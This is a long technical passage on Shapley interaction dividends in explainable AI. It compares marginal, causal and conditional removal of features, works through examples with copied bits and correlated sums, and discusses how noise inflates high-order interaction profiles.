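Marginal removal takes every single value from the data, but it can put values together that never occur together. On the copied bits, let only the first bit be present. Half of the rows supply zeros for the other two, and the model receives (1,0,0). The same happens for each of the six sets that are neither empty nor full. Half of their runs use inputs that cannot occur, and those runs decide how the output divides among the orders. The table shows five functions that agree on both rows of the copied data, at the instance (1,1,1):

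| Function | Each single bit | Each pair | All three bits | Profile over orders 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 for the first, 0 for the others | 0 | 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Mean of the three bits | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 1 if any bit is 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| 1 if at least two bits are 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 | 0%, 60%, 40% |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0%, 0%, 100% |

The result is even odder for the exclusive-or model. When one bit is a copy of the other, the model outputs 0 on every row that occurs. Yet its marginal dividends at (0, 0) are 1/2 for each bit and −1 for the pair, because they depend on the model's outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

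*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this objection with an engineered feature. A model takes X1, X2 and X3 = X1·X2. To compute v({1,2}), marginal removal keeps x1 and x2 and draws X3 from other rows, so the third input is almost never the product of the first two. The model has learned little about such inputs, but its predictions on them still affect the explanation.

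A dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and others (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminate on real inputs and behave differently on the artificial ones. The models then looked fair when examined with KernelSHAP, a common program for estimating Shapley values. The same trick would work on an order profile, since someone could add to the model a high-order function that is zero on all realistic inputs.

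### The reply that marginal removal describes the model

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v(S) by conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation that is easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that marginal removal is the right definition.

Their main example is f(x1, x2) = x1, where X1 is a bit and X2 is a copy of it. The model ignores its second input, but conditional removal gives that input a Shapley value of x1/2 − 1/4, which is never zero. Marginal removal gives it zero, which is the only right answer if the question is which inputs the model uses.

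They also ran an experiment on smartphone motion data. In each of 1,000 runs they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared each method's Shapley values with an answer they treated as correct. The values from marginal removal were closer. But the answer they used for feature j was its coefficient times x_j − μ_j, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiment measures how far the two methods differ on real data but cannot show which is right.

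Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict who would default. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their means, in the order given by the Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This too is nearly guaranteed for a linear score, because replacing a feature with its mean changes the score by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value. Still, the marginal ranking is what an applicant who wants a loan from this particular lender would need to know.

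Their second case is about using a model to learn about the world. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one gene from a group of similar ones. Conditional removal ranked the genes better than marginal removal, recovering more of the 40, because it spreads credit to genes that resemble the ones in the model. However, they got a similar improvement with marginal removal by fitting an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over similar genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

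These experiments all use linear models, whose marginal dividends are all of order 1, so they are evidence about how to share credit but not about the order of interactions. The distinction between model and data still applies to order. A network's outputs on strange inputs are fair evidence about whether it computes a high-order function, because they are part of the function. But a marginal profile can mislead about whether the network relies on high-order interactions to handle natural images, because many of the inputs used to compute the profile are mixtures of two images.

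Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a "catch-22", since conditional removal needs an extra model of how the features depend on each other. Chen and colleagues point out that the conflict disappears when the features are independent, and suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors. The copied bits have one such factor, the shared bit, and every function in the table above has order 1 when written in terms of it. For photographs or text, finding such factors is a hard research problem.

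### Intervening on the inputs or on the world

Janzing and colleagues call marginal removal interventional, and their reason for the word is a good one. They distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs that a program receives. Normally each input is a copy of the matching true feature. An intervention on the inputs in S overwrites those copies with x_S and leaves the object alone. The other inputs still come from real objects, so they keep their usual joint distribution:

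E[f(X) | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is marginal removal. The only causal fact required is that the program's inputs cause its output. How the true features influence one another is irrelevant, because the intervention does not change them.

Heskes and colleagues drop the distinction between features and inputs. Their intervention sets the season itself, so winter cools the air and the temperature input changes too. Typing "winter" into the program's season field would leave the temperature field unchanged. They call the result "causal" to distinguish it from the established use of "interventional".

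They computed Shapley values for two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, when the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 bike rentals. With marginal removal, the explanations for the two days were nearly the same, and most of the credit went to temperature. With causal removal, season also received credit on both days, so the explanations differed, because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

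The term "interventional" still causes confusion because it has two meanings. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses it for marginal removal, as most of this literature does. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists as interventional several papers that Chen and colleagues list as observational, and vice versa.

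The notation adds to the problem, because Bordt and von Luxburg write the interventional value function as E[f | do(x_S)], which a reader could easily take for an intervention on the world. Their result that additive models have no interactions holds only if do(x_S) means setting the model's inputs without changing the distribution of the other features, as a two-feature linear model shows.

### A sum with a causal link between its features

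Let f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where β1 and β2 are fixed coefficients. In the world, X1 influences X2 through X2 = a·X1 + noise. The noise is independent of X1, and all means are zero. Setting X1 to x1 moves the expected value of X2 to a·x1. Setting X2 has no effect on X1, whose mean stays zero. So under causal removal:

- v(∅) = 0
- v({1}) = β1·x1 + β2·a·x1
- v({2}) = β2·x2
- v({1,2}) = β1·x1 + β2·x2

The dividends are m({1}) = (β1 + β2·a)·x1, m({2}) = β2·x2 and

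m({1,2}) = −β2·a·x1.

If X1 has a mean of μ1 instead of zero, x1 − μ1 takes the place of x1 in the pair's dividend.

The pair has a dividend even though the model only adds its inputs. Heskes and colleagues split the effect of a feature into a direct part, through its own input, and an indirect part, through other features that change in response to it. Here the indirect effect of X1 is β2·a·x1. It counts towards m({1}) because X2 can change with X1 when only X1 is set. When X2 is also set, its value is fixed, so the pair's dividend subtracts the indirect effect.

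For a numerical case, let both coefficients be 1, let both features have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and take the instance (1, 1), where the output is 2. The four causal models that Heskes and colleagues built for such data then lead to these dividends:

| How the features come to depend on each other | m({1}) | m({2}) | m({1,2}) | Share of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 influences X2 | 1.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 22% |
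| X2 influences X1 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 22% |
| A hidden cause influences both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Each influences the other | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1.6 | 31% |

If the features share a hidden common cause, setting one gives no information about the other, so causal removal coincides with marginal removal. If the features influence each other, causal removal coincides with conditional removal. No test on the network or the data could distinguish the four rows, because f and the joint distribution are the same in all of them. The second-order share in the table therefore comes from an assumption about the causal structure.

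### The running example under causal removal

In the copied-bits example, suppose X1 is the original and the other two bits are copies of it. Setting X1 to 1 makes both copies 1, so the product is 1. Setting one or both copies to 1 doesn't change X1, which is still a fair bit, so the product is 1 half the time. Therefore v(S) is 1 if S contains feature 1 and 1/2 if it does not. The only nonzero dividend on a non-empty set is 1/2 on feature 1, so the whole profile is at order 1.

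If all three features are copies of a hidden fourth bit, no feature influences another. Causal removal then gives the same result as marginal removal, a dividend of 1/2 on the full set, which puts the whole profile at order 3. So under causal removal, the same product on the same data is purely first-order if the original bit is one of the model's inputs and purely third-order if it is not.

Causal removal can still produce impossible inputs. When X1 is the original and we set X2 to 1, half of the runs use (0,1,0), which never occurs in the data. The product outputs 0 on this input. A model that outputs 1 if any bit is 1 agrees with the product on all the data but outputs 1 on (0,1,0), so its causal dividends are different. Setting an effect regardless of its cause produces unusual inputs for the same reason that marginal removal does. In the bike example, holding the temperature at 13 degrees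 while drawing the season from the whole year creates midsummer days that are far too cold.

### What causal removal requires one to know

In principle, causal removal needs a full causal model of the features, including hidden causes. Heskes and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They add that even knowing the complete causal structure and the exact distribution of the data may not be enough to work out the effect of some interventions.

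Their practical method requires less from the user, who sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group with several features, the user also states whether the remaining dependence within it comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. For the bike data, they put the long-term trend first, then two variables for the season, then the weather. They assumed a common cause within the season group and mutual influence within the weather group.

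The method must then draw absent features from their distribution given some of the others, which the paper approximated with a normal distribution fitted to the training data. This makes causal removal slower than marginal removal, and errors in the fitted distribution carry over to the dividends.

Such an ordering is plausible for a table with seven well-understood columns. The full title of *cc-Shapley* (2026) states that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context", so supplying such knowledge still has advocates. For deep networks on images, the causal order of the pixels is hard to specify. The most natural assumption may be that neighbouring pixels depend on each other because they show the same scene, and that repainting one pixel does not change the next. All the dependence then comes from hidden common causes, and Heskes and colleagues prove that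 in this case causal removal reduces to marginal removal, so it produces the same mixed images.

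## Conditioning on the features that remain

Conditional removal draws the absent features only from cases that match the present ones, so it never shows the model a mixture of two images. But it can produce nonzero dividends of every order even when the model is a plain sum, whereas with fixed baselines or marginal removal, no nonzero dividend can have a higher order than the interactions in the model.

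### Why the averaging argument fails

If the data are a finite table, v(T) is the average of f over the rows that match the instance x on every feature in T, so the model runs only on real rows. As T grows, fewer rows match.

The averaging theorem for marginal removal requires every row to have the same weight in every v(T). Under conditioning, a row that matches x on feature 1 but not on feature 2 counts towards v({1}) but not towards v({1,2}). The weights change from one term of the alternating sum to the next, so a conditional dividend is not an average of baseline dividends.

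The effect is easiest to see in an additive model, where f is a sum of functions g_i(x_i). Its conditional values are:

v(S) = [sum of g_i(x_i) over i in S] + [sum of E[g_j(X_j) | X_S = x_S] over j outside S]

For an additive model, the conditional expectation is the sum of the present features' own terms and a forecast of the absent features' terms. The present features' terms give dividends only to single features. The forecast uses all the present features together and is generally not the sum of the forecasts from each one alone, so interactions can appear even though the model is additive. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that conditional Shapley values recover the parts of an additive model when the features are independent, and they use a sum of two correlated features to show that the result fails without independence.

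### A sum of correlated features

Let f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where the features are jointly normal with zero means, unit variances and correlation ρ. Knowing that X1 = x1 moves the expected value of X2 to ρ·x1, and the same holds the other way round. So:

- v(∅) = 0
- v({1}) = β1·x1 + β2·ρ·x1
- v({2}) = β2·x2 + β1·ρ·x2
- v({1,2}) = β1·x1 + β2·x2

Subtracting the smaller values from the last one gives

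m({1,2}) = −ρ·(β2·x1 + β1·x2).

Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same term for any means and variances. Each feature's own dividend includes a contribution from what it reveals about the other, and the pair's dividend subtracts both contributions. If X1 influences X2, the pair's dividend under causal removal subtracts only the term with x1, because setting X2 does not change X1.

With both coefficients equal to 1, the pair's dividend is −ρ·(x1 + x2). For the same model and correlation, it is −2ρ at (1, 1) and zero at (1, −1).

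Three features are enough for a third-order dividend. Let f = x1 + x2 + x3 at the instance (1, 1, 1), with zero means, unit variances and a correlation of 0.5 between every two features. One present feature predicts 0.5 for each of the other two, so v = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Two present features predict 0.667 for the third, so v = 2.667. With all three present, v = 3. The dividends are then:

- each single feature: 2
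- each pair: 2.667 − 2 − 2 = −1.333
- all three features: 3 − 3 · 2.667 + 3 · 2 = 1

The triple gets a dividend because two present features overlap as predictors. Each predicts 0.5 alone, but together they predict 0.667 rather than 1. Measured by absolute value, dividends of order 1 make up 55% of the total strength, those of order 2 make up 36%, and those of order 3 make up 9%.

The distortion grows quickly with the number of features. With n features and the same correlation of 0.5, the value with k features present is k·(n + 1)/(k + 1), and each set of k features has a dividend of size (n + 1)/(k + 1), positive for odd k and negative for even k. For ten features, the output is 10, but the absolute dividends add up to 2,036. Only 2.7% of that total is at order 1, and the mean order is 4.5. With a fixed baseline at the means, or with marginal removal, every nonzero dividend would be at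 order 1.

So a high average order under conditional removal is no evidence that a network combines its inputs in a complicated way, because simply adding ten moderately correlated inputs is enough to produce one.

### The running example

For the product of three copied bits at (1, 1, 1), one present bit already fixes the other two. The value is 1/2 with no bits present and 1 with one, two or three, so:

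- each single bit: 1 − 1/2 = 1/2
- each pair: 1 − 2 + 1/2 = −1/2
- all three bits: 1 − 3 + 3 − 1/2 = 1/2

The absolute profile of the three copies is 43%, 43% and 14%. Three independent bits have the same absolute profile, because conditional and marginal removal coincide for them and every dividend is 1/8. The absolute profile therefore cannot distinguish three independent bits that the model really multiplies from one bit that appears three times. The signed profile does distinguish them, since it is 43%, 43% and 14% for the independent bits and 300%, −300% and 100% for the copies.

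Any function that outputs 0 on (0,0,0) and 1 on (1,1,1) would have the same dividends, because conditional removal never evaluates it on other inputs. Examples include x1 alone, the mean of the bits, the majority rule and the rule that outputs 1 if any bit is 1. The marginal profiles of these functions ranged from purely first-order to purely third-order. Under conditional removal, the dividends of the exclusive-or of two copied bits are all zero, since it outputs 0 on every row that occurs.

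More copies raise the order further. If a model returns x1 and the data contain ten copies of that bit, each of the 1,023 non-empty sets has a dividend of size 1/2, and the mean order is about 5.

### Features the model never uses

The model uses only one of those ten copies. Under a fixed baseline or marginal removal, every set that contains an unused feature has a dividend of zero, but under conditional removal such a set can have a nonzero dividend.

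Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the same function as Janzing and colleagues, f(x1, x2) = x1, where X2 depends on X1. If the features are normal with zero means, unit variances and correlation ρ, the dividends are x1 for the first feature, ρ·x2 for the second and −ρ·x2 for the pair. The second feature, which the function does not use, has a main effect and an interaction that cancel once x1 is known. Its Shapley value is ρ·x2/2, because it receives all of its own dividend but only half of the pair's.

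Adding an unused column to the data can also change the order profile. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider f = x1 + x3, where all the features are bits and X3 is always equal to X2. Take fair bits with X1 independent of the other two, and the instance (1, 1, 1). If the explanation lists only features 1 and 3, each has a dividend of 1/2 and there is no interaction. If it lists feature 2 as well, features 2 and 3 each have a dividend of 1/2 and their pair has −1/2, so a quarter of the absolute strength is now at order 2. The Shapley values change from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/2 for feature 1 and 1/4 for each copy. (Sivill and Flach state that the copies each get more than feature 1, which is not so for fair bits, but they are right that the comparison between features 1 and 3 depends on whether feature 2 is listed.)

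People preparing a data set often have to decide whether to keep a nearly duplicate column. Under conditional removal, that decision affects how much the model's features appear to interact, even if the model ignores the column.

### An experiment with known correlations

Fumagalli and colleagues tested how far correlation changes an explanation when the true function is known. They drew 10,000 samples of four normal features with zero means and unit variances, and gave every two features the same correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target was

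2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3

plus a little noise, so the fourth feature had no effect. They fitted a linear model with the right terms to the data, which explained over 99% of the variance in a separate test set. Because the distribution was known, they could sample from the exact conditional distributions instead of estimating them. They explained the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) and averaged the results over 30 repetitions.

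The experiment measured each feature's own dividend, its Shapley value, and the change in output when only that feature is removed. When the features were uncorrelated, the results agreed across all the removal schemes. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal gave the fourth feature a large dividend of its own, about equal to those of the other three. Removing any single feature changed the output little, because the remaining three predicted it well.

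The formula and the distribution determine the exact values, which also show what happens to the interactions:

| Correlation | Own dividend of features 1, 2 and 3 | Own dividend of feature 4 | Sum of all interactions | Change when feature 1 is removed last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 each | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 each | 3.5 | −9.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 each | 6.4 | −18.8 | 0.1 |

When the features are uncorrelated, the interactions are the two product terms in the formula, and each contributes 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the function is the same, but its interactions add up to −18.8 because they offset what the single-feature dividends gained from the features predicting one another. This total still includes the two real interactions, but the dividends give no way to separate them from the rest.

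Because this test uses a model of known form and exact conditional distributions, the distortion comes from the definition of conditional removal, and better estimation would not correct it.

### Synergy and redundancy

A conditional interaction can arise because the model combines features or because the features carry overlapping information. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, call these synergy and redundancy, and propose distinguishing them by the covariance, across instances in the data, between a set's dividend and the model's output. They call the interaction synergistic if the covariance is positive, since the dividend then tends to move in the same direction as the output, and redundant if it is negative.

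For the sum of two correlated features, the covariance is −2ρ·(1 + ρ). This is negative when the correlation is positive, so the test correctly indicates redundancy, but it is positive when the correlation is negative, so the test indicates synergy in a model that only adds. For the product x1·x2, the covariance is 1 − 3ρ², so the test indicates synergy up to a correlation of about 0.58 and redundancy above it. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that such covariances mix synergy and redundancy. They also prove that Shapley values cannot separate the two, which is unsurprising because the Shapley value divides both kinds of dividend among features in the same way.

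*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) studies the same problem for a whole data set instead of one instance. It measures the predictive power of a feature set by how much of the target's variance the best predictor can explain using only that set. If the value of each feature set in the game is its predictive power, the dividend of a pair is the joint power of the two features minus the sum of their separate powers.

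In one example, a model predicts exam points from whether a student did the homework and whether the student studied for at least ten hours. Each habit adds 4 points, with no bonus for having both, and 75% of students have both habits or neither. Each feature alone explains 9 units of variance and both together explain 12, so the pair's dividend is 12 − 9 − 9 = −6.

In another example, homework is worth 4 points and attending a review session is worth 2, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session. Homework alone explains 2.25 units, attendance alone explains none, and together they explain 3. The pair's dividend is therefore +0.75, even though the points again add up. Attendance explains nothing alone because students who attend are less likely to have done the homework, but it helps once the homework is known. So the sign of a dividend is not enough to tell whether it comes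 from the model or from the data.

The two sources can also cancel completely. König and colleagues take Y = X1 + X2 + c·X1·X2 with normal features. With no correlation and c = 0, each feature explains half the variance and together they explain all of it. The same is true with a correlation of 0.5 and c equal to the square root of 6. The pair's dividend is zero in both cases, although the second function contains a strong interaction. A method that uses only the values of the game cannot distinguish the two cases.

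To solve this, they also fit the best additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature, and treat whatever it misses as the pure interaction. In the second case, the interaction accounts for 26% of the variance, and the dependence between the features cancels exactly that amount. For house prices in California, they found that the importance of longitude and latitude comes mostly from interactions, which makes sense because specifying a location takes both. Closeness to the ocean was useful alone but largely redundant once the other features were known.

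### Decompositions designed for dependent features

Statisticians had already tried to define interactions so that dependence between features would not create them. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, Hooker (2007) did this by changing the definition of the components, and Chastaing and colleagues (2012) by making assumptions about the data distribution. Both approaches give a unique decomposition in which many, but not all, components are uncorrelated.

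For two features, the pure interaction in König and colleagues is the same as the one based on Hooker's work. They define it in Theorem 5 by the condition that Ferrere and colleagues also use. For a pair, this condition means that neither feature alone can predict any part of the interaction.

This condition removes the false interaction from a sum, because the best additive model of x1 + x2 is x1 + x2 itself and nothing is left over. For the product x1·x2 with zero means and unit variances, solving the condition gives

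x1·x2 − a·(x1² + x2²) + a·(1 − ρ²), where a = ρ/(1 + ρ²).

The table compares it with the conditional dividend at the instance (2, 2):

| Function | Term for the pair | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | conditional dividend | 0 | −2 | −3.6 |
| x1 + x2 | pure interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1·x2 | conditional dividend | 4 | 0.5 | −2.3 |
| x1·x2 | pure interaction | 4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

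At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional dividends of the sum and the product are both clearly negative, while the pure interaction is zero for the sum and slightly positive for the product. The product's pure interaction shrinks as the correlation rises, because x1·x2 is then almost the same as x1², which depends on only one feature. König and colleagues stress that a pure interaction depends on the data as well as on the function.

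These decompositions are therefore better for finding out whether interactions are needed to reproduce a model on realistic inputs. They do not measure how the model behaves on other inputs. König and colleagues note that Hooker's full decomposition is generally hard to compute. Their own method needs only three extra model fits. Because it compares two groups of features at a time, it can show whether a feature interacts with the rest, but not at what order.

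Exact copies remain a problem for this approach. If X1 and X2 are always equal, x1 could be assigned entirely to the first feature, entirely to the second, or half to each, and no condition based on the data can distinguish these options. The running example with copied bits therefore has no unique answer. The value function is also harder to interpret. Under conditional removal, v(S) is the expected output given the features in S, whereas under a decomposition for dependent features it is only the sum of the components inside S.

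### The case for conditioning, and the case against it

That simple reading is the main argument for conditional removal. Covert and colleagues treat v(S) as a prediction made with partial information. They prove that, for a given data distribution, averaging the model over the conditional distribution of the absent features is the only choice that makes the predictions for different sets consistent with the rules of probability. The result holds for classifiers that estimate probabilities and for regression models that estimate averages.

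In the product of copied bits, every row whose first bit is 1 has an output of 1, so anyone who knows that the first bit is 1 should predict 1. Marginal removal predicts 1/2 instead. Covert and colleagues show that marginal removal is consistent with the data only if the features are independent, and that a fixed baseline is consistent only if the features always have their baseline values.

Beechey and colleagues make a related argument for software agents that choose actions from what they observe. When some observations are missing, the conditional average best approximates the agent's actual behaviour, because it has the lowest mean squared error of any rule that uses only the remaining observations.

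The other main argument for conditional removal is that it avoids impossible inputs. Researchers call this staying on the data manifold, the small region of input space that real cases occupy. Enouen and Liu credit Frye and colleagues (2021) with drawing attention to this idea. In their account, baseline and marginal removal depend too much on a model's algebraic form and too little on how it behaves on the data.

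But some people want to know the algebraic form. Covert and colleagues point out that an optimal classifier's conditional value v(S) equals the true probability of the class given the features in S. Any two optimal classifiers therefore have the same conditional dividends, even if they work differently inside or would respond differently to unusual inputs. These dividends describe how evidence combines in the world, and the network is only used to measure this.

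Sivill and Flach report the practical objection that an explanation may lead people to change a feature that has no effect on the outcome. They also describe a counterargument. If X2 causes X3 in the world and the model uses X3, an explanation that gives X2 no credit misleads anyone who wants to act on it. Conditional removal does not settle this, because it gives credit to both causes and mere correlates.

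The objections seem to me decisive for measuring interaction order when the features are strongly dependent. A model that only adds up its features may have high-order conditional dividends, and a conditional dividend may be zero even when the features really interact in the model. Conditional profiles are still useful for studying how the evidence in an image or a sentence fits together, rather than how a network processes it.

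### Estimating the conditional distributions

Nobody knows the exact conditional distributions of natural data, and with n features there are 2^n sets to condition on. The obvious estimate is to keep the rows of the data that match the present features, but Covert and colleagues note that this works badly when features are continuous or numerous. Almost no two photographs agree on a thousand pixels. They describe several alternatives:

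- A generative model, trained on the data, fills in the absent features. Frye and colleagues used one, and other researchers found that generative infilling improved several existing explanation methods for images.
- A surrogate, a second model trained on inputs with random features masked, learns to reproduce the original model's output on the complete input. If it minimises squared error perfectly, its output is the conditional average.
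- The original model can itself train on inputs with missing features. The choice of what to mask must not depend on the input, or the model's output need no longer equal the conditional average.
- A separate model for each feature set should give the best approximation, since each has a simple task, but ten features already require 1,024 models.

Each method introduces its own errors, and errors distort the dividends more under conditional removal than under marginal removal. With marginal removal, one can use the same sample of background rows for every feature set. The averaging theorem then holds exactly for that sample, so an additive model has no interactions even if the sample contains a single row. Conditional removal needs a different distribution for each feature set, and each estimate has its own error. Suppose f = x1 + x2 with independent features, and the estimates of v(∅), v({1})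 and v({2}) are off by e0, e1 and e2. The pair's dividend should be zero but is e0 − e1 − e2.

Systematic errors also produce spurious dividends. If someone fits a normal distribution to two independent features and finds a correlation of 0.1, the same sum has a pair dividend of −0.2 at (1, 1). If a surrogate does not reproduce the original model exactly on complete inputs, then v(D) differs from f(x), and the dividends explain the surrogate instead of the network.

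Even under marginal removal, sampling error can create false interactions when the model is not additive. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, which outputs 0 or 1 depending on the colour of the square that a point falls in. On evenly spread data, a checkerboard in k dimensions has only one interaction, of order k. With too few samples, the estimates showed false interactions of lower orders. For k = 3, these disappeared as the sample grew. For k = 7, they could easily detect the true interaction but could not estimate it precisely with a reasonable number of samples.

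The same problem appeared with a nearest-neighbour classifier on real commuting data. Using 500 background rows for each value produced false interactions, including some of orders 4 and 5, which vanished with 5,000 rows. Using all 133,549 rows changed little further. Conditional removal by matching would make most of those rows unavailable. Sets with many present features would have the fewest matches, and only high-order dividends use those sets.

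## Why high-order dividends react most to small changes in masked outputs

Small changes in masked outputs can come from estimation errors, a slightly different baseline, a new sample of background rows or the rounding of a model's scores. In the worst case, the effect of such a change on a dividend doubles with each feature added to the set.

### The worst case

A dividend of order k is an alternating sum of 2^k outputs, one for each subset of its k features. If two removal schemes give outputs that differ by at most e on every subset, the two dividends can differ by up to 2^k·e, because the differences in the individual terms can add up. With e = 0.01, the dividend of a single feature can change by up to 0.02 and the dividend of ten features by up to about 10.

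The change in a dividend of k features reaches its limit of 2^k·e when the outputs rise by e on subsets of even size and fall by e on subsets of odd size, because these changes alternate in sign just as the terms of the sum do. The same pattern changes every dividend by its limit at once. With ten features and e = 0.01, the absolute changes across all dividends add up to 0.01·3^10, or about 590.

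Most differences between schemes change high-order dividends far less. If one scheme raises every output by the same amount, only the dividend of the empty set changes. If the difference is a sum of separate contributions from the present features, no dividend above order 1 changes. High-order dividends change a lot only when the difference varies irregularly from one subset to the next.

### Independent noise

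Suppose each masked output has a random error with mean zero and variance s², independent of the errors on other subsets. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2^k masked outputs. The variances of independent errors add up in either case, so the dividend has variance 2^k·s². Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) prove this for ordinary dividends and for OR interactions in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*. The standard deviation is 2^(k/2)·s, which is about 1.4s for a single feature, 8s for six features and 32s for ten.

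Noise in the input has a milder effect. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) considers a dividend U of order k with a single product term and every feature at a distance τ from its baseline. Noise of standard deviation σ on each feature gives the dividend a variance of U²·((1 + σ²/τ²)^k − 1). If σ is a tenth of τ, the dividend's standard deviation is 10% of U at order 1 and 32% at order 10. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports an experiment where the variance under input noise grew roughly exponentially with order. High-order sets contain more noisy features, but Cheng and colleagues found that the ratio of noise to signal in the image regions was about the same at every order, so higher relative noise does not explain the instability.

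### The order profile of pure noise

If the masked outputs were nothing but noise, they would still have an order profile. There are "n choose k" sets of order k, and the typical size of their dividends is proportional to 2^(k/2), so the expected strength at order k is proportional to "n choose k" · 2^(k/2). Our own calculation for ten features gives:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
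|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strength | 0.2% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% | 25.0% | 20.2% | 10.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

The mean order is about 5.9, and about 60% of the strength is at order six or above. We call this the noise floor.

Very little noise is enough for the floor to dominate a profile. Suppose an additive model has ten features that each contribute 0.1, so that the output rises from 0 to 1 as features are added. Its true strength totals 1, all at order 1. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, or 0.1% of the output's range, we calculate that the noise contributes a strength of about 5.4. Only 16% of the total strength is then at order 1, and 50% is at order 6 or above. Rounding a score to two decimal places typically introduces errors about three times as large as this noise.

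We therefore can't interpret a high-order share until we compare it with the noise floor. To do that, we need to estimate s, for example from how much the masked outputs vary between equally reasonable ways of filling in the absent features. A tenth-order dividend is evidence of an interaction only if its magnitude is well above 32s.

A fixed threshold does not solve this, because it can remove most of the low-order noise while keeping most of the high-order noise. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count an interaction of any order only if its size is at least 3% of the average gap between the output with all features present and the output with none. If s were 1% of that gap, ordinary dividends made only of noise would pass this threshold 3% of the time at order 1, 71% at order 6 and 93% at order 10.

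### Irregular outputs without randomness

A trained network's outputs may jump around as features are added or removed, because training has not shaped its response to most off-distribution inputs. These jumps affect an alternating sum as noise would, even though the network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same masked input.

How much they matter depends on how similar the errors are for similar masks. Suppose the errors of two subsets have correlation c if the subsets differ in one feature, c² if they differ in two, and so on. Each feature in the set then multiplies the variance of the dividend by 2 − 2c instead of 2. For ten features, we calculate:

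| Correlation c | Variance at order k | Mean order | Share at order six or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^k · s² | 5.9 | 60% |
| 0.5 | s² | 5.0 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.2^k · s² | 3.2 | 6% |

Errors grow with order only if c is below 0.5. At c = 0.5, every dividend has the same variance, but the middle orders still contribute the most variance in total because they contain the most sets.

Untrained networks have profiles of this kind. Their weights are random, but they are still fixed functions. Ren and colleagues treated ten patches of each image as features and found that medium orders dominated before training, producing a spindle-shaped profile. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes this shape to noise in the untrained network's output.

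In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) again found a spindle shape, this time in the interactions that networks gained while overfitting. They attribute the shape to patterns that don't carry over to new data. They may be right, but almost any irregular change in the masked outputs would produce a hump in the middle orders, so we can't identify the cause from the shape alone.

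A smooth response to masking can also produce large high-order effects. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) studies a network that estimates which player is winning. Masking stones can leave one colour with many more stones than the other. The network's score saturates on such boards, meaning that further stones hardly change it. The paper derives that this saturation makes interaction effects grow with order.

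The effect can be strong even in a simpler model with ten features, where the output is the number of present features, capped at 5. Each single feature has a dividend of 1. The dividends of orders 2 to 5 are zero because the cap doesn't affect sets that small. For orders 6 to 10, the dividends per set are −1, 5, −15, 35 and −70, respectively. Although the full output is only 5, the absolute dividends add up to 1,915, with 99.5% of that total at order 6 or above. The function does contain these interactions, but they all come from the cap on an otherwise additive count.

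### Averaging over backgrounds

A marginal dividend is the average of baseline dividends, so its noise floor can be lower. If the errors are independent across background rows, averaging over N rows reduces their variance from s² to s²/N. In the additive example above, 100 rows would cut the share at order six or above from 50% to 21%.

Averaging over more rows divides the error by the same factor at every order, so the error still grows with order at the same rate. Raising the order by one doubles the variance, so we need twice as many rows to keep the same absolute precision. A tenth-order dividend therefore needs 512 times as many rows as a first-order one.

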